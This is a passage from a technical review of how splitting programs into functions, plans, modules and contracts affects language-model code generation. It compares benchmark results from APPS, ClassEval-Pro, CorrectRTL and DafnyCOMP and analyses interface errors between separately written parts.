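On the introductory APPS problems, adding functions raised the first-attempt score by 3.5 points over renaming alone. With 25 attempts, renaming alone did just as well. The functions therefore seem to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, without helping it solve new ones. On CodeContests, only the functions helped. They raised the score from 6.4% to 8.3%, which Jain and colleagues describe as a 30% improvement, but the gain amounts to about three of the 165 problems.

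Examples in the prompt had a similar effect to training. The model solved 14.2% of the introductory problems on the first attempt when the prompt included two original programs as examples, and 17.5% when it included modular versions of the same programs.

The plans added little, and those the model wrote for new problems were often vague or wrong. On the 109 CodeContests problems for which Jain and colleagues had plans taken from correct solutions, giving the model those plans raised the share it solved within 100 attempts from 15.4% to 28.1%. This agrees with the evidence from Parsel and DecompRL that planning is the bottleneck, although a plan taken from a correct solution also reveals the algorithm.

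### Removing the functions by hand

Kang and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 had changed more than the structure when it rewrote the programs. To check, they based a measure of modularity on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. If you draw the code as $N$ steps joined by $E$ arrows, its complexity is $E - N + 2$. Code that runs straight through scores 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1.

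Their ideal is one function for every five points of complexity, rounded down. If a program has total complexity $C$ and uses $n$ functions, its modularity score is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{n}{m^*}\right), \quad \text{where } m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{C}{5} \right\rfloor.$$

A program with complexity 17 should have three functions, so it scores 0.67 if it has two. When $m^*$ is zero, a program scores 1 if it has at least one function and 0 if it has none.

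This score is based on the number of functions, regardless of whether the split makes sense. For the APPS task of counting even substrings, the single-loop program scores 0 and the version with three functions scores 1, although the task is too simple to need splitting.

Kang and colleagues then asked a model to solve a new problem in a single pass, with two solved problems in the prompt as examples. They used four types of example code. The first two were human contest solutions, one type with functions and the other without. For the third, GPT-3.5 split the function-free solutions into functions. For the fourth, people undid that split by replacing each function call with the function's body. The last two types should therefore differ only in whether the code is split into functions.

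These are the first-attempt scores:

| Example code | APPS, Code Llama 7B | APPS, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeContests, Code Llama 7B | CodeContests, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeContests, GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, with functions | 2.4% | 9.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% |
| Human, without functions | 3.3% | 10.7% | 2.6% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Rewritten, with functions | 4.5% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 8.0% | 14.3% |
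| Rewritten, functions removed | 4.2% | 12.6% | 4.4% | 8.2% | 14.4% |

On APPS, GPT-3.5's rewriting helped both models, but at least two thirds of the gain remained after people removed the functions. On CodeContests, removing the functions slightly improved the score for all three models in the table. It also raised the score of the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama from 3.4% to 5.6%, but lowered that of the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder from 9.4% to 8.8%.

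So something else in the rewritten code must have helped, and descriptive names are a good candidate. One example program simulates bombs that set each other off on a grid. The original uses the variable names `a`, `Q`, `c` and `r`. GPT-3.5 changed them to names such as `grid`, `queue` and `initial_bomb_row`, and these remained when people removed the functions. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that renaming alone helped on APPS.

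Kang and colleagues also tested 100 human-written programs one at a time as the only example in the prompt. Programs with higher modularity scores led to slightly worse results, with a correlation of −0.34 for Code Llama and −0.21 for DeepSeek-Coder. Differences in modularity would account for only about 12% and 4% of the variation in performance, and programs with many functions may also differ in length or style. The models predicted modular and non-modular code about equally well, which suggests they had no strong bias toward either.

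This is good evidence that functions add little to code shown as examples, but it doesn't overturn the training result of Jain and colleagues. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models only on the human solutions. Training on solutions without functions gave better results, 8.7% against 6.1% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, but different people had written the two sets. They didn't train on rewritten code with the functions removed because it was too expensive to produce. Both groups varied only the code a model saw, and neither had a model write the parts of a program separately.

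### Putting the modules into the reasoning

Modularization-of-Thought puts the structure in the plan instead of the code. In *MoT*, Pan and Zhang (2026) prompt a model to outline its solution at three levels: the main tasks, the steps within each task, and the detailed operations within each step. For each item, the model writes down the purpose, the reason for the chosen approach and how to carry it out. It then follows the outline to write the function signatures and fill in the code. Unlike in Parsel, the model has access to the code it has already written.

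They compared this with simpler prompts. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step before writing code. Self-planning uses a few worked examples to get the model to list the steps first. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) credits self-planning as the first method to add a systematic planning phase to code generation. They ran the comparison on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

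| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, HumanEval | GPT-4o mini, LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-R1, HumanEval | DeepSeek-R1, LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem only | 88.4% | 26.7% | 93.3% | 64.8% |
| Chain of thought | 87.8% | 33.6% | 92.6% | 74.2% |
| Self-planning | 87.2% | 21.9% | 85.4% | 66.4% |
| MoT | 92.1% | 38.3% | 95.1% | 75.3% |
| MoT outline, program written in one go | 82.9% | – | 58.5% | – |

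MoT had the best score in every column. The last row should show how much of its lead came from writing the code in modules, since the model kept the three-level outline but wrote the program in one go. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 35 points lower this way than with no outline. An outline alone shouldn't lower the score that much for a model that solves 93% of the problems unaided, so the prompt may have caused some other problem. This makes the drop weak evidence that modules help.

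The reported token counts are puzzling too. With MoT, GPT-4o mini generated an average of 282 tokens per HumanEval problem, fewer than the 358 it generated when given only the problem. That seems too few to include both the code and an outline with reasons for each step.

Pan and Zhang warn about over-modularisation, in which needless functions make a program longer and harder to follow. To prevent it, they limit the outline to three levels and tell the model to write simple steps directly instead of giving each one a function. When they tried other depths with GPT-4o mini, the HumanEval score was 83.5% with one level, 85.4% with two and 87.2% with four, all lower than with no outline. The precautions don't always work. One of their sample programs uses five functions to find the largest sum among several lists and divide it by a number. One of these functions wraps Python's built-in `sum`,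 and another does the division.

An outline can also worsen results on easy tasks. On NL2Repo-Bench, where the model has to write whole projects, MoT raised GPT-5's average share of tests passed from 21.7% to 29.7% overall but lowered it from 38.4% to 34.8% on the easy projects.

### What do tests and separate writing add?

As the CodeT results showed, tests can help a lot without splitting the program into parts. Another example is AgentCoder, a system in which one copy of a model writes a program, another writes tests, and the first revises the program when it fails them. According to *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, AgentCoder raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval from 90.4% to 96.3%. Without the test results and the revisions, the score was 87.8%, lower than for GPT-4o alone. The pattern was similar for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which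 scored 93.9% alone, 95.1% with AgentCoder, and 89.6% with AgentCoder but without the test results.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that selecting among a model's programs raised its contest scores. The model, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 trained for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. In simulated contests from the website Codeforces, it had a rating of 1,807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised this to 2,092, and a more elaborate selection method raised it to 2,214. At the olympiad, the system scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for random choices from the same programs.

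The benefit of writing the parts separately is less clear. *Lang-PINN* (2025) describes a system that writes neural networks for solving physical equations. On six equations, writing the code component by component succeeded more than twice as often as writing it in one pass. But the system could regenerate only the faulty components and keep the rest, so easier repair may explain part of the gain.

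Writing the parts of a short function separately can lower accuracy. When Pan and Zhang ran Parsel with GPT-4o mini on HumanEval, it solved 71.8% of the problems, about 17 percentage points fewer than the model solved from the problem alone. Parsel used only about 2,800 tokens per problem, including prompts, so it can't have had many implementations to recombine. The required format seems to have lowered accuracy, with little recombination to offset the loss.

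### What does a single pass mean for a reasoning model?

Codex could not revise earlier lines when it wrote a program in one pass, but a reasoning model can write several drafts before it answers, so a single pass can already include a trial implementation. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) found complete programs, unit tests and unusual inputs in the reasoning of such models.

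If the model can also run code, the single pass can include real tests. OpenAI reports that o3, the successor to o1, often checked its fast program by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their results on small inputs. The model learned this strategy during reinforcement learning, without anyone programming it in.

The same work compares o3 with o1-ioi on the six problems from the 2024 olympiad. For o1-ioi, OpenAI divided each problem into its scoring subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask. For o3, it used a single prompt with the full problem, sampled about 1,000 programs, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64 points, almost twice as many as o1-ioi and enough for a gold medal. This shows that a better model can do without an elaborate system around it, but it doesn't test decomposition, because the model also changed and o1-ioi still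 wrote a complete program for each subtask, which is a restricted version of the whole problem.

Later contest systems use a similar approach. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system that outscored the best human contestant at the IOI. The system combines extra training on contest problems with repeated revision of its answers.

*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) examines cases in which a model uses up its output limit on reasoning and never writes the program. Splitting the program into shorter tasks might reduce that risk, but the model may then have to reason about the problem again for each part. The prompts that Decugis and colleagues used for DecompRL allow the model to reason before it writes each function, so the 48 short generations for a six-function plan could become 48 rounds of reasoning.

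### Do planning prompts still help reasoning models?

On short programming tasks, the benefit of a plan has mostly disappeared. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, tested self-planning on six sets of Python problems. It raised GPT-3.5's average score by 8.7 points, from 46.5% to 55.2%, but GPT-5's by only 1.2 points, from 59.8% to 61.1%. GPT-5's whole gain came from one set of harder problems, where its score rose by 11 points, while its average on the other five sets fell by 0.7 points. On short problems in 12 programming languages, self-planning raised GPT-3.5's score by 16 points and lowered GPT-5's by two.

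These figures probably exaggerate how quickly planning loses its value. GPT-5 mini wrote all the plans, so GPT-3.5 got help from a much better model, while GPT-5 got help from a weaker one.

The results for o1-mini avoid part of that problem. With a chain of thought written by GPT-4o, a model of roughly similar ability, o1-mini scored 94.1% on HumanEval, and 93.9% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but at 94% there was little room for improvement.

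For contest problems, there doesn't seem to be a clean test, one that gives a reasoning model the same number of tokens with and without a plan, on problems newer than its training data. Pan and Zhang's LiveCodeBench results come closest, and they don't show a clear decline in MoT's gain when the model is a reasoning model. MoT added 11.6 points for GPT-4o mini and 10.5 for DeepSeek-R1. But simply asking DeepSeek-R1 to reason step by step gave 9.4 of those points, which is odd because it already does so. Its score with only the problem may have been low for an unrelated reason, such as its answer format. MoT beat chain-of-thought prompting by 4.7 points for GPT-4o mini and 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1, so the hierarchy itself may matter less for a reasoning model.

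Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, tested a different kind of help: letting the model work as an agent that could write, run and debug code over many steps. They gave several models, including o3, 216 Codeforces problems published after the models' release, with a limit of $2 per problem. Each model worked either as an agent or by writing whole programs from scratch until one was correct or the money ran out. The models solved more problems at every budget when they wrote independent programs.

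They also give a rule for choosing between methods. If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the better method for a large budget is the one with the higher value of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}.$$

Suppose a quick attempt costs one cent and works 10% of the time, while a careful one costs five cents and works 40% of the time. For the same five cents, five quick attempts produce at least one correct program about 41% of the time, so they are slightly better value. This comparison assumes that attempts fail independently and that there is a way to tell which program is correct.

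In the experiment, independent sampling could submit one program after another until the Codeforces judge accepted one, while a full agent run produced a single answer. This gave sampling a large advantage, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the agents were furthest behind at small budgets, when sampling had made few submissions.

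## Does it matter how the program is cut up?

Parsel, FunCoder and DecompRL each divide a program differently. They also differ in how they use tests and how many candidates they choose from, so their scores don't show which division works best. Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with ClassEval-Pro, the set of 300 Python classes from April 2026. They had five models write the same classes in five ways, all without running tests or choosing among candidates.

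### Five ways to write one class

Each task gives the model a skeleton of the class that lists each method's signature and docstring. The experiment tests the effects of the order in which models write the methods and how much of the other code they can see. It doesn't test how well models divide a program into parts, because the skeleton already does that. The classes have about nine methods on average and are more than a hundred lines long. To make them unfamiliar to the models, Chen and colleagues merged classes from GitHub projects created in 2025 or later, often from unrelated fields, such as a database query builder and a game player's inventory.

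Suppose the skeleton of a shop class lists the methods `total`, `checkout` and `price_of`, in that order. `checkout` needs to call `total`, and `total` needs to call `price_of`. The five strategies then work like this:

| Strategy | Order of writing | Finished code the model can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole class | One continuous output | Everything written so far |
| Method by method | `total`, `checkout`, `price_of` | The methods listed earlier |
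| Isolated fragments | Any | None |
| Bottom-up | `price_of`, `total`, `checkout` | The methods it may need to call |
| Top-down | `checkout`, `total`, `price_of` | The methods that will call it |

For the bottom-up and top-down strategies, the system first works out which methods call each other or share data, and sorts them into levels. Bottom-up starts with the methods that depend on nothing, and top-down goes through the same levels in reverse. FunCoder goes back to rewrite a method once its helpers exist, but Chen and colleagues don't mention doing this. With isolated fragments, even the import statements and the class definition come from separate requests, and software joins the pieces at the end.

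### Which strategy worked best?

A class counts as correct only if it passes every test, including tests that call several methods in sequence. These are the shares of classes that each model got right on a single attempt:

| Model | Whole class | Method by method | Isolated fragments | Top-down | Bottom-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9% | 20.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% | 37.3% |
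| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7% | 45.4% | 1.3% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-480B | 45.6% | 37.9% | 13.5% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40.5% | 38.3% | 7.5% | 35.3% | 38.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 45.1% | 32.7% | 21.7% | 44.5% | 31.5% |

Isolated fragments scored lowest for every model. Writing method by method was usually worse than writing the whole class, and never much better. The two orders based on dependencies, top-down and bottom-up, gave mixed results. Bottom-up raised GPT-5.1's score by 9.4 points and lowered Kimi-K2's by 13.6, while Qwen3-480B scored about the same either way. On average across the five models, top-down scored 41.6%, whole classes 40.8% and bottom-up 39.8%, so neither order has a general advantage over a single pass.

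Chen and colleagues conclude that ordering by dependency helps weaker models, but only GPT-5.1 fits that pattern. The next weakest model, Qwen3-30B, did worse with both orders. GPT-5.1's single-pass result is also odd, because about 24% of its methods passed no test in any of five attempts, compared with 6% for Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model. If GPT-5.1 were only making small mistakes, most of its methods would pass at least one test. Some of its whole-class answers may therefore have been incomplete or unusable, and shorter requests may have helped mainly by avoiding that.

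Gemini gained 3.7 points from top-down, or about 11 classes out of 300. The gain could be real, since top-down still led by five points when Gemini had five attempts per class. But top-down was the best of four alternatives to a single pass, and picking the best of four results after the fact tends to exaggerate the gain.

Kimi-K2's poor result with bottom-up could have come from a faulty analysis of the dependencies. In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026), Liang, Ying and colleagues asked eight models to put the methods of 100 shorter classes in dependency order. Each model put some method before one it depends on in 3 to 11 of the classes. The mistakes clustered in a few classes where the everyday order of events differs from the order of the dependencies. For example, models tend to put adding an item before restocking it, even where the calls in the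 code require the reverse.

But a faulty analysis can't be the whole explanation, because top-down uses the same analysis and Kimi-K2 scored 44.5% top-down. The results over several attempts suggest that the bottom-up runs varied a lot from one attempt to the next. With five attempts per class, Kimi-K2 solved 54.0% of the classes bottom-up and 56.0% as whole classes, so most of the gap disappeared. On one attempt, 35% of its bottom-up methods passed no tests, but only 8% failed that badly in all five attempts. Bottom-up makes a chain of requests, and one bad answer early on can ruin everything that builds on it.

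The table also counts every attempt equally, although a bottom-up attempt takes more computation. It needs one request for the analysis and then several more, each including the skeleton and the code so far. GPT-5.1 got 35.8% of classes right within three whole-class attempts and 39.0% within five, so one bottom-up attempt, at 37.3%, did about as well as three to five whole-class attempts with someone to pick out the right one. That makes the extra requests worthwhile if no tests are available. For Gemini, three whole-class attempts reached 58.1%, well above the 48.4% from one top-down attempt.

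The way Chen and colleagues built the tasks may slightly favour writing the whole class in one pass. A language model wrote a reference solution for each skeleton, and a task stayed in the set only if that solution passed all the tests. If the model wrote these solutions in one pass, as seems likely, the set contains only classes that a model has managed to write that way.

### Do classes fail because the methods don't fit together?

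When Qwen3-480B wrote whole classes, 84.2% of its methods were correct, but only 45.6% of its classes were. Chen and colleagues infer that models can write the individual methods but have trouble coordinating them.

The gap doesn't show this, because a class with nine methods has nine chances to go wrong. If each method had an independent 84.2% chance of being right, all nine would be right only

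$$0.842^9 \approx 21\%$$

of the time. The model did more than twice as well as that. A gap of this kind would therefore appear even if no method ever conflicted with another.

Liang and colleagues describe a similar gap in a system that uses tests to help write each method. With the two best models, about 91% of methods and 71% of classes were correct. These classes have about four methods each. If each method independently had a 91% chance of being correct, all four would be correct about 69% of the time, so chance alone would again produce a gap of about this size.

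The calculation doesn't rule out interface errors either. Qwen3-480B's mistakes were concentrated in some of the classes, which would happen if those classes were harder or if one wrong assumption about shared data broke several methods at once.

Tests in which models write each piece without seeing the others give better evidence. Under this condition, Qwen3-480B's share of correct methods fell from 84.2% to 48.9%. The methods were no harder to write, so most of the loss must come from the missing context or from joining the pieces. The share of correct classes fell by at least ten percentage points for all five models.

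Gemini's drop to 1.3% is so large that it probably has an additional cause. Only 8.0% of its methods were correct, and 61% passed no test in any of five attempts. A mismatch between two methods wouldn't normally do so much damage, but a faulty class definition can stop every method in the class from running. Kimi-K2's fall from 45.1% to 21.7% is probably a better guide to how much harm isolation does.

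The most direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who took 100 failed classes for each strategy, all with at least some working methods, and had three annotators look for the main cause of each failure. Logic errors, in which the code runs but does the wrong thing, made up 56.2% of the 500 cases. Dependency errors, in which the class lacks or misuses a field, method or library it needs, made up 38.0%.

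One dependency error involved a method called `base_select`, which builds a database query. According to the skeleton, it takes two optional arguments and looks up the current table in the object's stored data. The model added a third, required argument for the table. The new version looks reasonable by itself, but any method that calls `base_select` as the skeleton describes will crash.

Another error came from isolated fragments. In simplified form, with an invented method name, it looked like this:

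```python
# From one request
def __init__(self):
    self._session_id = None

# From another request
def has_session(self):
    return self.session_id is not None     # no such field
```

One fragment stores the session's identifier under a name with an underscore, and the other looks it up under a name without one. Either name would have worked if both fragments had used it.

The mix of errors differed between strategies. When the model wrote whole classes, 44 of the 100 failures were dependency errors, even though it could see all its earlier code, so interface errors are not limited to programs written in parts. There were 53 dependency errors when it wrote method by method and 37 when it wrote isolated fragments. Top-down and bottom-up averaged 28 dependency errors, but they had more logic errors (63 and 67) than whole classes (50).

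These differences may come partly from the models, because Chen and colleagues took each strategy's failures only from the model that did best with it. If they chose that model by single-attempt score, the whole-class and bottom-up failures both came from Qwen3-480B, which makes those two strategies easier to compare. With bottom-up, the model made fewer dependency errors but more logic errors, and its overall score barely changed. Perhaps working through the levels helped the model handle what each method needed, without helping it implement what the class should do.

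The figures are also shares of failures, so they don't show how often each kind of error occurred overall. Dependency errors made up a smaller share of failures in isolated fragments than in whole classes, but the fragments failed far more often. And the annotators looked only at classes with some working methods, which left out those in which a mismatch had broken every method.

### How earlier class-level tests compare

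Three of the five strategies come from the original *ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, August 2023), which tested 11 models on 100 hand-written classes with 412 methods in total. The best model, GPT-4, got 37.6% of the classes right on a single attempt.

Writing the whole class at once was the best strategy only for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With five attempts per class, GPT-4's success rate was 6 to 9 percentage points higher with this strategy than with the other two. The nine weaker models did better when they wrote the methods separately. For instance, the success rate of CodeGeeX, an open model with 13 billion parameters, was 9 points higher method by method than in a single pass. Du and colleagues suggest that the weaker models couldn't make good use of long instructions, so requests for one method at a time were easier for them to follow.

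A year later, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried similar strategies in *JavaBench*, testing five models on four student projects in Java, each with more than 20 classes. No model completed a project correctly, although undergraduates had passed about 91% of the tests on average.

Faults in ClassEval distorted its comparison of the strategies. Du and colleagues print a sample skeleton for a vending machine. Its constructor, the code that sets up a new object, makes the stock an empty list and the balance an empty dictionary, but the methods' docstrings treat the stock as a dictionary and the balance as a number. Code that follows the constructor will fail the tests, however well the model can program.

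Liang and colleagues repaired faults of this kind across the benchmark, along with tests that gave different results from one run to the next. They then ran eight newer models on both versions. These are the average shares of classes the models got right:

| Strategy | Original ClassEval | Repaired version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole class | 38.5% | 46.6% |
| Method by method | 28.8% | 41.8% |
| Isolated methods | 24.4% | 34.6% |

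The repairs cut the gap between writing whole classes and writing method by method from about ten points to five. Liang and colleagues think writing method by method suffered more from the faults because each misreading stayed in the prompt and misled the model later. That can't be the full explanation, because a model writing the whole class also builds on its earlier misreadings.

The remaining five points may have a simpler cause. When a model works method by method, the original ClassEval prompts include the finished methods and the description of the next one, but not the descriptions of later ones. In the shop example, the model would have to write `total` without any information about `price_of`. It might then write its own price lookup, and the class would contain two versions of the same logic. Chen and colleagues say they follow the same procedure, so the missing descriptions might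 explain why working method by method produced the most dependency errors in their sample.

Isolated methods scored 12 points below whole classes on the repaired ClassEval, while isolated fragments scored 28 points below whole classes on ClassEval-Pro. The ClassEval-Pro classes are longer and have more dependencies, but their fragments were also generated with less shared context. In ClassEval, the skeleton supplies the constructor, and each request for an isolated method includes it, so every method can use the right field names. The mix-up over `session_id` would be much less likely there.

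The advantage weak models once got from writing methods separately had also disappeared. The weakest of the eight newer models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, got 33% of the repaired classes right when it wrote the whole class at once, 28% when it wrote each method in isolation and 16% when it worked method by method. Two stronger models did slightly better method by method than in one pass, Qwen3-Coder 30B by six classes out of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash by two. Each model wrote each class only once per strategy, so differences this small may be due to chance.

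Liang and colleagues also built a system that orders the methods by dependency, gives the model a few tests for each one, and allows up to three repairs. For every model, it scored 12 to 26 points higher than the best of the three simple strategies, but those strategies had no tests. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B improved the most, from 45% to 71%, and needed repairs on only 15 of the 412 methods. Most of its gain therefore came before any repair, probably because the tests in the prompt showed exactly what each method should do. A whole-class prompt could include the same tests, and without that comparison it is unclear how much splitting the class contributed.

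### Splitting a circuit by its type

In all of these class experiments, the skeleton already determined the parts. *CorrectRTL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the model has to decide where to divide the program. The programs are written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They specify which values a circuit stores between clock ticks and the logic that computes new ones.

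They compiled 200 circuit designs, averaging 120 lines, and compared several ways for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write them. In the first, the model wrote the whole design in one pass. In plain splitting, it divided the specification into blocks, with an instruction for each, and then wrote each block separately. A third way also split the specification, but the system first sorted each module into one of five types and gave the model advice on how to divide that type.

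For a circuit that moves between a fixed set of states, such as a traffic light controller, the advice is to separate the block that stores the current state from the block that works out the next one. For a circuit made of smaller circuits, the model has to list every component and give the exact width of every wire between them. For circuits with no memory, it has to give every output a value in every case.

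Formal verification software checked each finished design against a correct one, so weak tests couldn't let a faulty design through. These are the shares of designs that were correct at each stage:

| Method | First draft | With retrieved examples | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pass | 20.5% | – | 20.5% |
| Plain splitting | 20.5% | 28.0% | 32.8% |
| Splitting by circuit type | 28.0% | 40.0% | 49.0% |

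The first drafts give the fairest comparison because no method had examples or corrections at that stage. Plain splitting did exactly as well as a single pass. Splitting by type produced 15 more correct designs out of 200.

Wang and colleagues describe what went wrong with plain splitting. Some blocks overlapped, so two of them generated the same signal. Some plans included blocks for testing the circuit, which nobody had asked for. Circuits with states often ended up as a single block that left some outputs undefined in certain cases. In those cases the hardware keeps the old value, which gives the circuit memory that the designer never intended. When the software joined the blocks, the design could fail because a signal had two definitions or because two blocks gave different widths for the same connection.

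Several of these are faults in the plan, so recombination wouldn't fix them. They also show how much the class experiments gain from a ready-made skeleton, which prevents problems such as two methods turning out to be the same.

Still, the 7.5-point gain doesn't come only from better cuts. Some of the advice, such as giving every output a value in every case, is about writing correct circuits and would also help in a single pass. Wang and colleagues say that general design guidelines failed to correct many recurring mistakes, but their comparison doesn't include a single-pass version given the same advice for each type.

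The later columns also include two other kinds of help. For each block, the system looked up similar blocks in a library of 9,246 working examples and showed them to the model. The system then wrote an assertion about each block, a statement that must always hold, such as "this counter is zero after a reset". If the verification software found a case that broke the assertion, the model rewrote only that block.

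The single-pass version had neither the checking and correction of blocks nor the retrieved example code, so the difference between 20.5% and 49.0% is not the effect of splitting alone. When Wang and colleagues checked and corrected the blocks of designs written in one pass, the score rose from 20.5% to 23.7%. They didn't retrieve example code for those designs, although a system could use the full specification to search for examples.

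Splitting may have made the examples and corrections more effective, though. A short description of one block is a more precise search query than the specification of a whole circuit. The examples and corrections also helped more when the blocks were better, together adding 12.3 points to plain splitting and 21 points to splitting by type.

The model also seems to have had little trouble with the overall structure of the circuits. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the blocks in each generated design matched those in the correct one, by type and order. The similarity was between 74% and 96% for every size of design and every method, including writing everything in one pass. This is a coarse measure, because two designs can have the same kinds of blocks and connect them differently. But it suggests that most mistakes were in the details of the signals inside the blocks, which have to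 be exactly right. Those details became harder to get right as the designs grew. Even with splitting by type, examples and corrections, only 12% of the largest designs, those with 300 lines or more, were correct.

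## Why do parts that work alone fail together?

In both *CorrectRTL* and ClassEval-Pro, some failures came from parts that looked correct on their own but did not work together. There are several kinds of these interface errors, and a remedy for one kind may not fix another.

### How two sensible parts can disagree

The simplest mismatch is in the function signature. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that renamed the function `edit_file` to `edit_files` and made it accept several files. A second agent, working in its own copy of the project, kept writing code that expected a single filename. In the merged program, a command failed because it received a list of files instead of one name.

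Two parts can also disagree about the form of the data they share. In an example from Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, one agent stores records in a list and another looks them up in a dictionary. With invented names, the code might look like this:

```python
# Written by one agent
def add_student(self, student_id, name):
    self.students.append((student_id, name))    # a list of pairs

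# Written by another
def get_name(self, student_id):
    return self.students[student_id]            # expects a dictionary
```

With three students in the list, `get_name(412)` crashes. `get_name(0)` is worse, because it returns a pair instead of a name and the program keeps running. Mismatched units can also cause silent errors, for instance when one function returns a delay in seconds and the next treats it as milliseconds.

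Hidden shared state is harder to spot, because the parts may agree about every name, type and unit:

```python
def median(readings):
    readings.sort()                       # reorders the caller's own list
    return readings[len(readings) // 2]

def latest(readings):
    return readings[-1]
```

Suppose a sensor records 5, then 9, then 7. The latest reading is 7, but if the program calls `median` first, the list becomes 5, 7, 9 and `latest` returns 9.

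Parts can also differ in how they handle errors. In a shop's program, a function that looks up a price might raise an error for an unknown item, return nothing, or return 0. If the calling code is written to handle an error but gets 0, the shop charges nothing for the item. Sometimes one part guarantees slightly less than the next part needs. A function that returns this week's orders may return an empty list, while the function that averages them divides by the number of orders, so the program fails in the first week without orders.

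A plain-language description rarely settles these points. "Return the median of the readings" could describe a function that sorts the caller's list or one that sorts a copy. Descriptions mostly cover what a function does when nothing goes wrong, because a human colleague can read the code or ask about the rest. A model that has only the plan has to guess the missing details.

Tests of single parts miss these errors because whoever writes the test also supplies the other side of the interface. A test of `get_name` would probably set up a dictionary by hand, and a test of `median` would give it a fresh list and check the number it returns. Both tests pass because they rest on the same assumptions as the code.

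### DafnyCOMP: restoring the contracts between functions

The most exact measurement of this problem uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program does what it should. Each method has a contract. A `requires` line states what must be true when another method calls it, and an `ensures` line states what will be true when it finishes. When a method calls others, Dafny checks it using their contracts, not their code, much as Parsel's prompts include only the descriptions of helper functions.

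The method `DigitSum` below is based on an example from DafnyComp's project page, and the other two methods are illustrations:

```
method DigitSum(n: int) returns (sum: int)
    requires n >= 0
{ ... }                        // adds up the digits of n

method SquareRoot(x: int) returns (root: int)
    requires x >= 0
{ ... }

method RootOfDigits(n: int) returns (r: int)
    requires n >= 0
{
    var s := DigitSum(n);
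    r := SquareRoot(s);        // error: can't prove that s >= 0
}
```

A sum of digits is never negative, so this program would run without errors. But Dafny rejects it because `DigitSum`'s contract lacks the line `ensures sum >= 0`.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, built the DafnyCOMP benchmark from such cases. They joined two to five Python functions from programming exercises into chains in which each function's output became the next one's input, and had Claude Sonnet 4 translate the chains into Dafny programs that the verifier accepted. Then they removed the contracts and asked 13 models to restore them.

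In the version that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the best model restored 2% of the chains within eight attempts, and most models restored less than 1%. Another 100 programs with branching calls were also very hard. The first version of the paper reported 7% for its best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 3.69% overall, compared with 58% and 68% on two sets of single functions. The 3.69% seems to be a mistake, since the 13 results in the same paper average about 1.3%.

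The drop is larger than independent errors would produce. A model that got each function right 58% of the time would get a chain of three right about 20% of the time. But the functions in DafnyCOMP are also harder. Xu and colleagues chose functions with complicated control flow, and a typical program needs seven loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop repeats), compared with about two in DafnyBench, one of the single-function sets. The task also differs, because DafnyBench removes the invariants and leaves the contracts in place. A model that restored each contract correctly 29% of the time would fall to about 2% on these chains, even if combining functions added no difficulty. Testing models on the same functions singly and then in chains would show how much of the drop comes from combining them.

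Xu and colleagues also sorted 900 failures by cause. The most common, at 39.2%, was specification fragility, in which a contract is too weak, too strong or incomplete for the rest of the chain, as with `DigitSum`. In 21.7% of failures, the code contradicted the statements meant to describe it (implementation–proof misalignment). One model, for example, added the claim that 0 is at least 1. Another 14.1% came from reasoning instability, such as an invariant that stops being true partway through a loop. The remaining 25% included syntax errors and timeouts. Only specification fragility is clearly an interface problem, because the others can occur inside a single function.

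They conclude that the models' architecture is to blame, but the way they built the benchmark suggests otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the original contracts in small pieces, using the verifier's error messages for up to ten rounds of corrections, and produced accepted programs for 564 of 1,200 chains. It could evidently write contracts that fit together when it got feedback. When it had to restore contracts to 300 of those programs without error messages, it succeeded on 3.3% in eight attempts.

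DafnyCOMP tests how well models write contracts for existing code, so a low score doesn't mean that a model's programs would fail when run. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a correct program can fail verification because it lacks a strong enough invariant, and that a program can pass because its contract is too weak to express what the programmer wanted.

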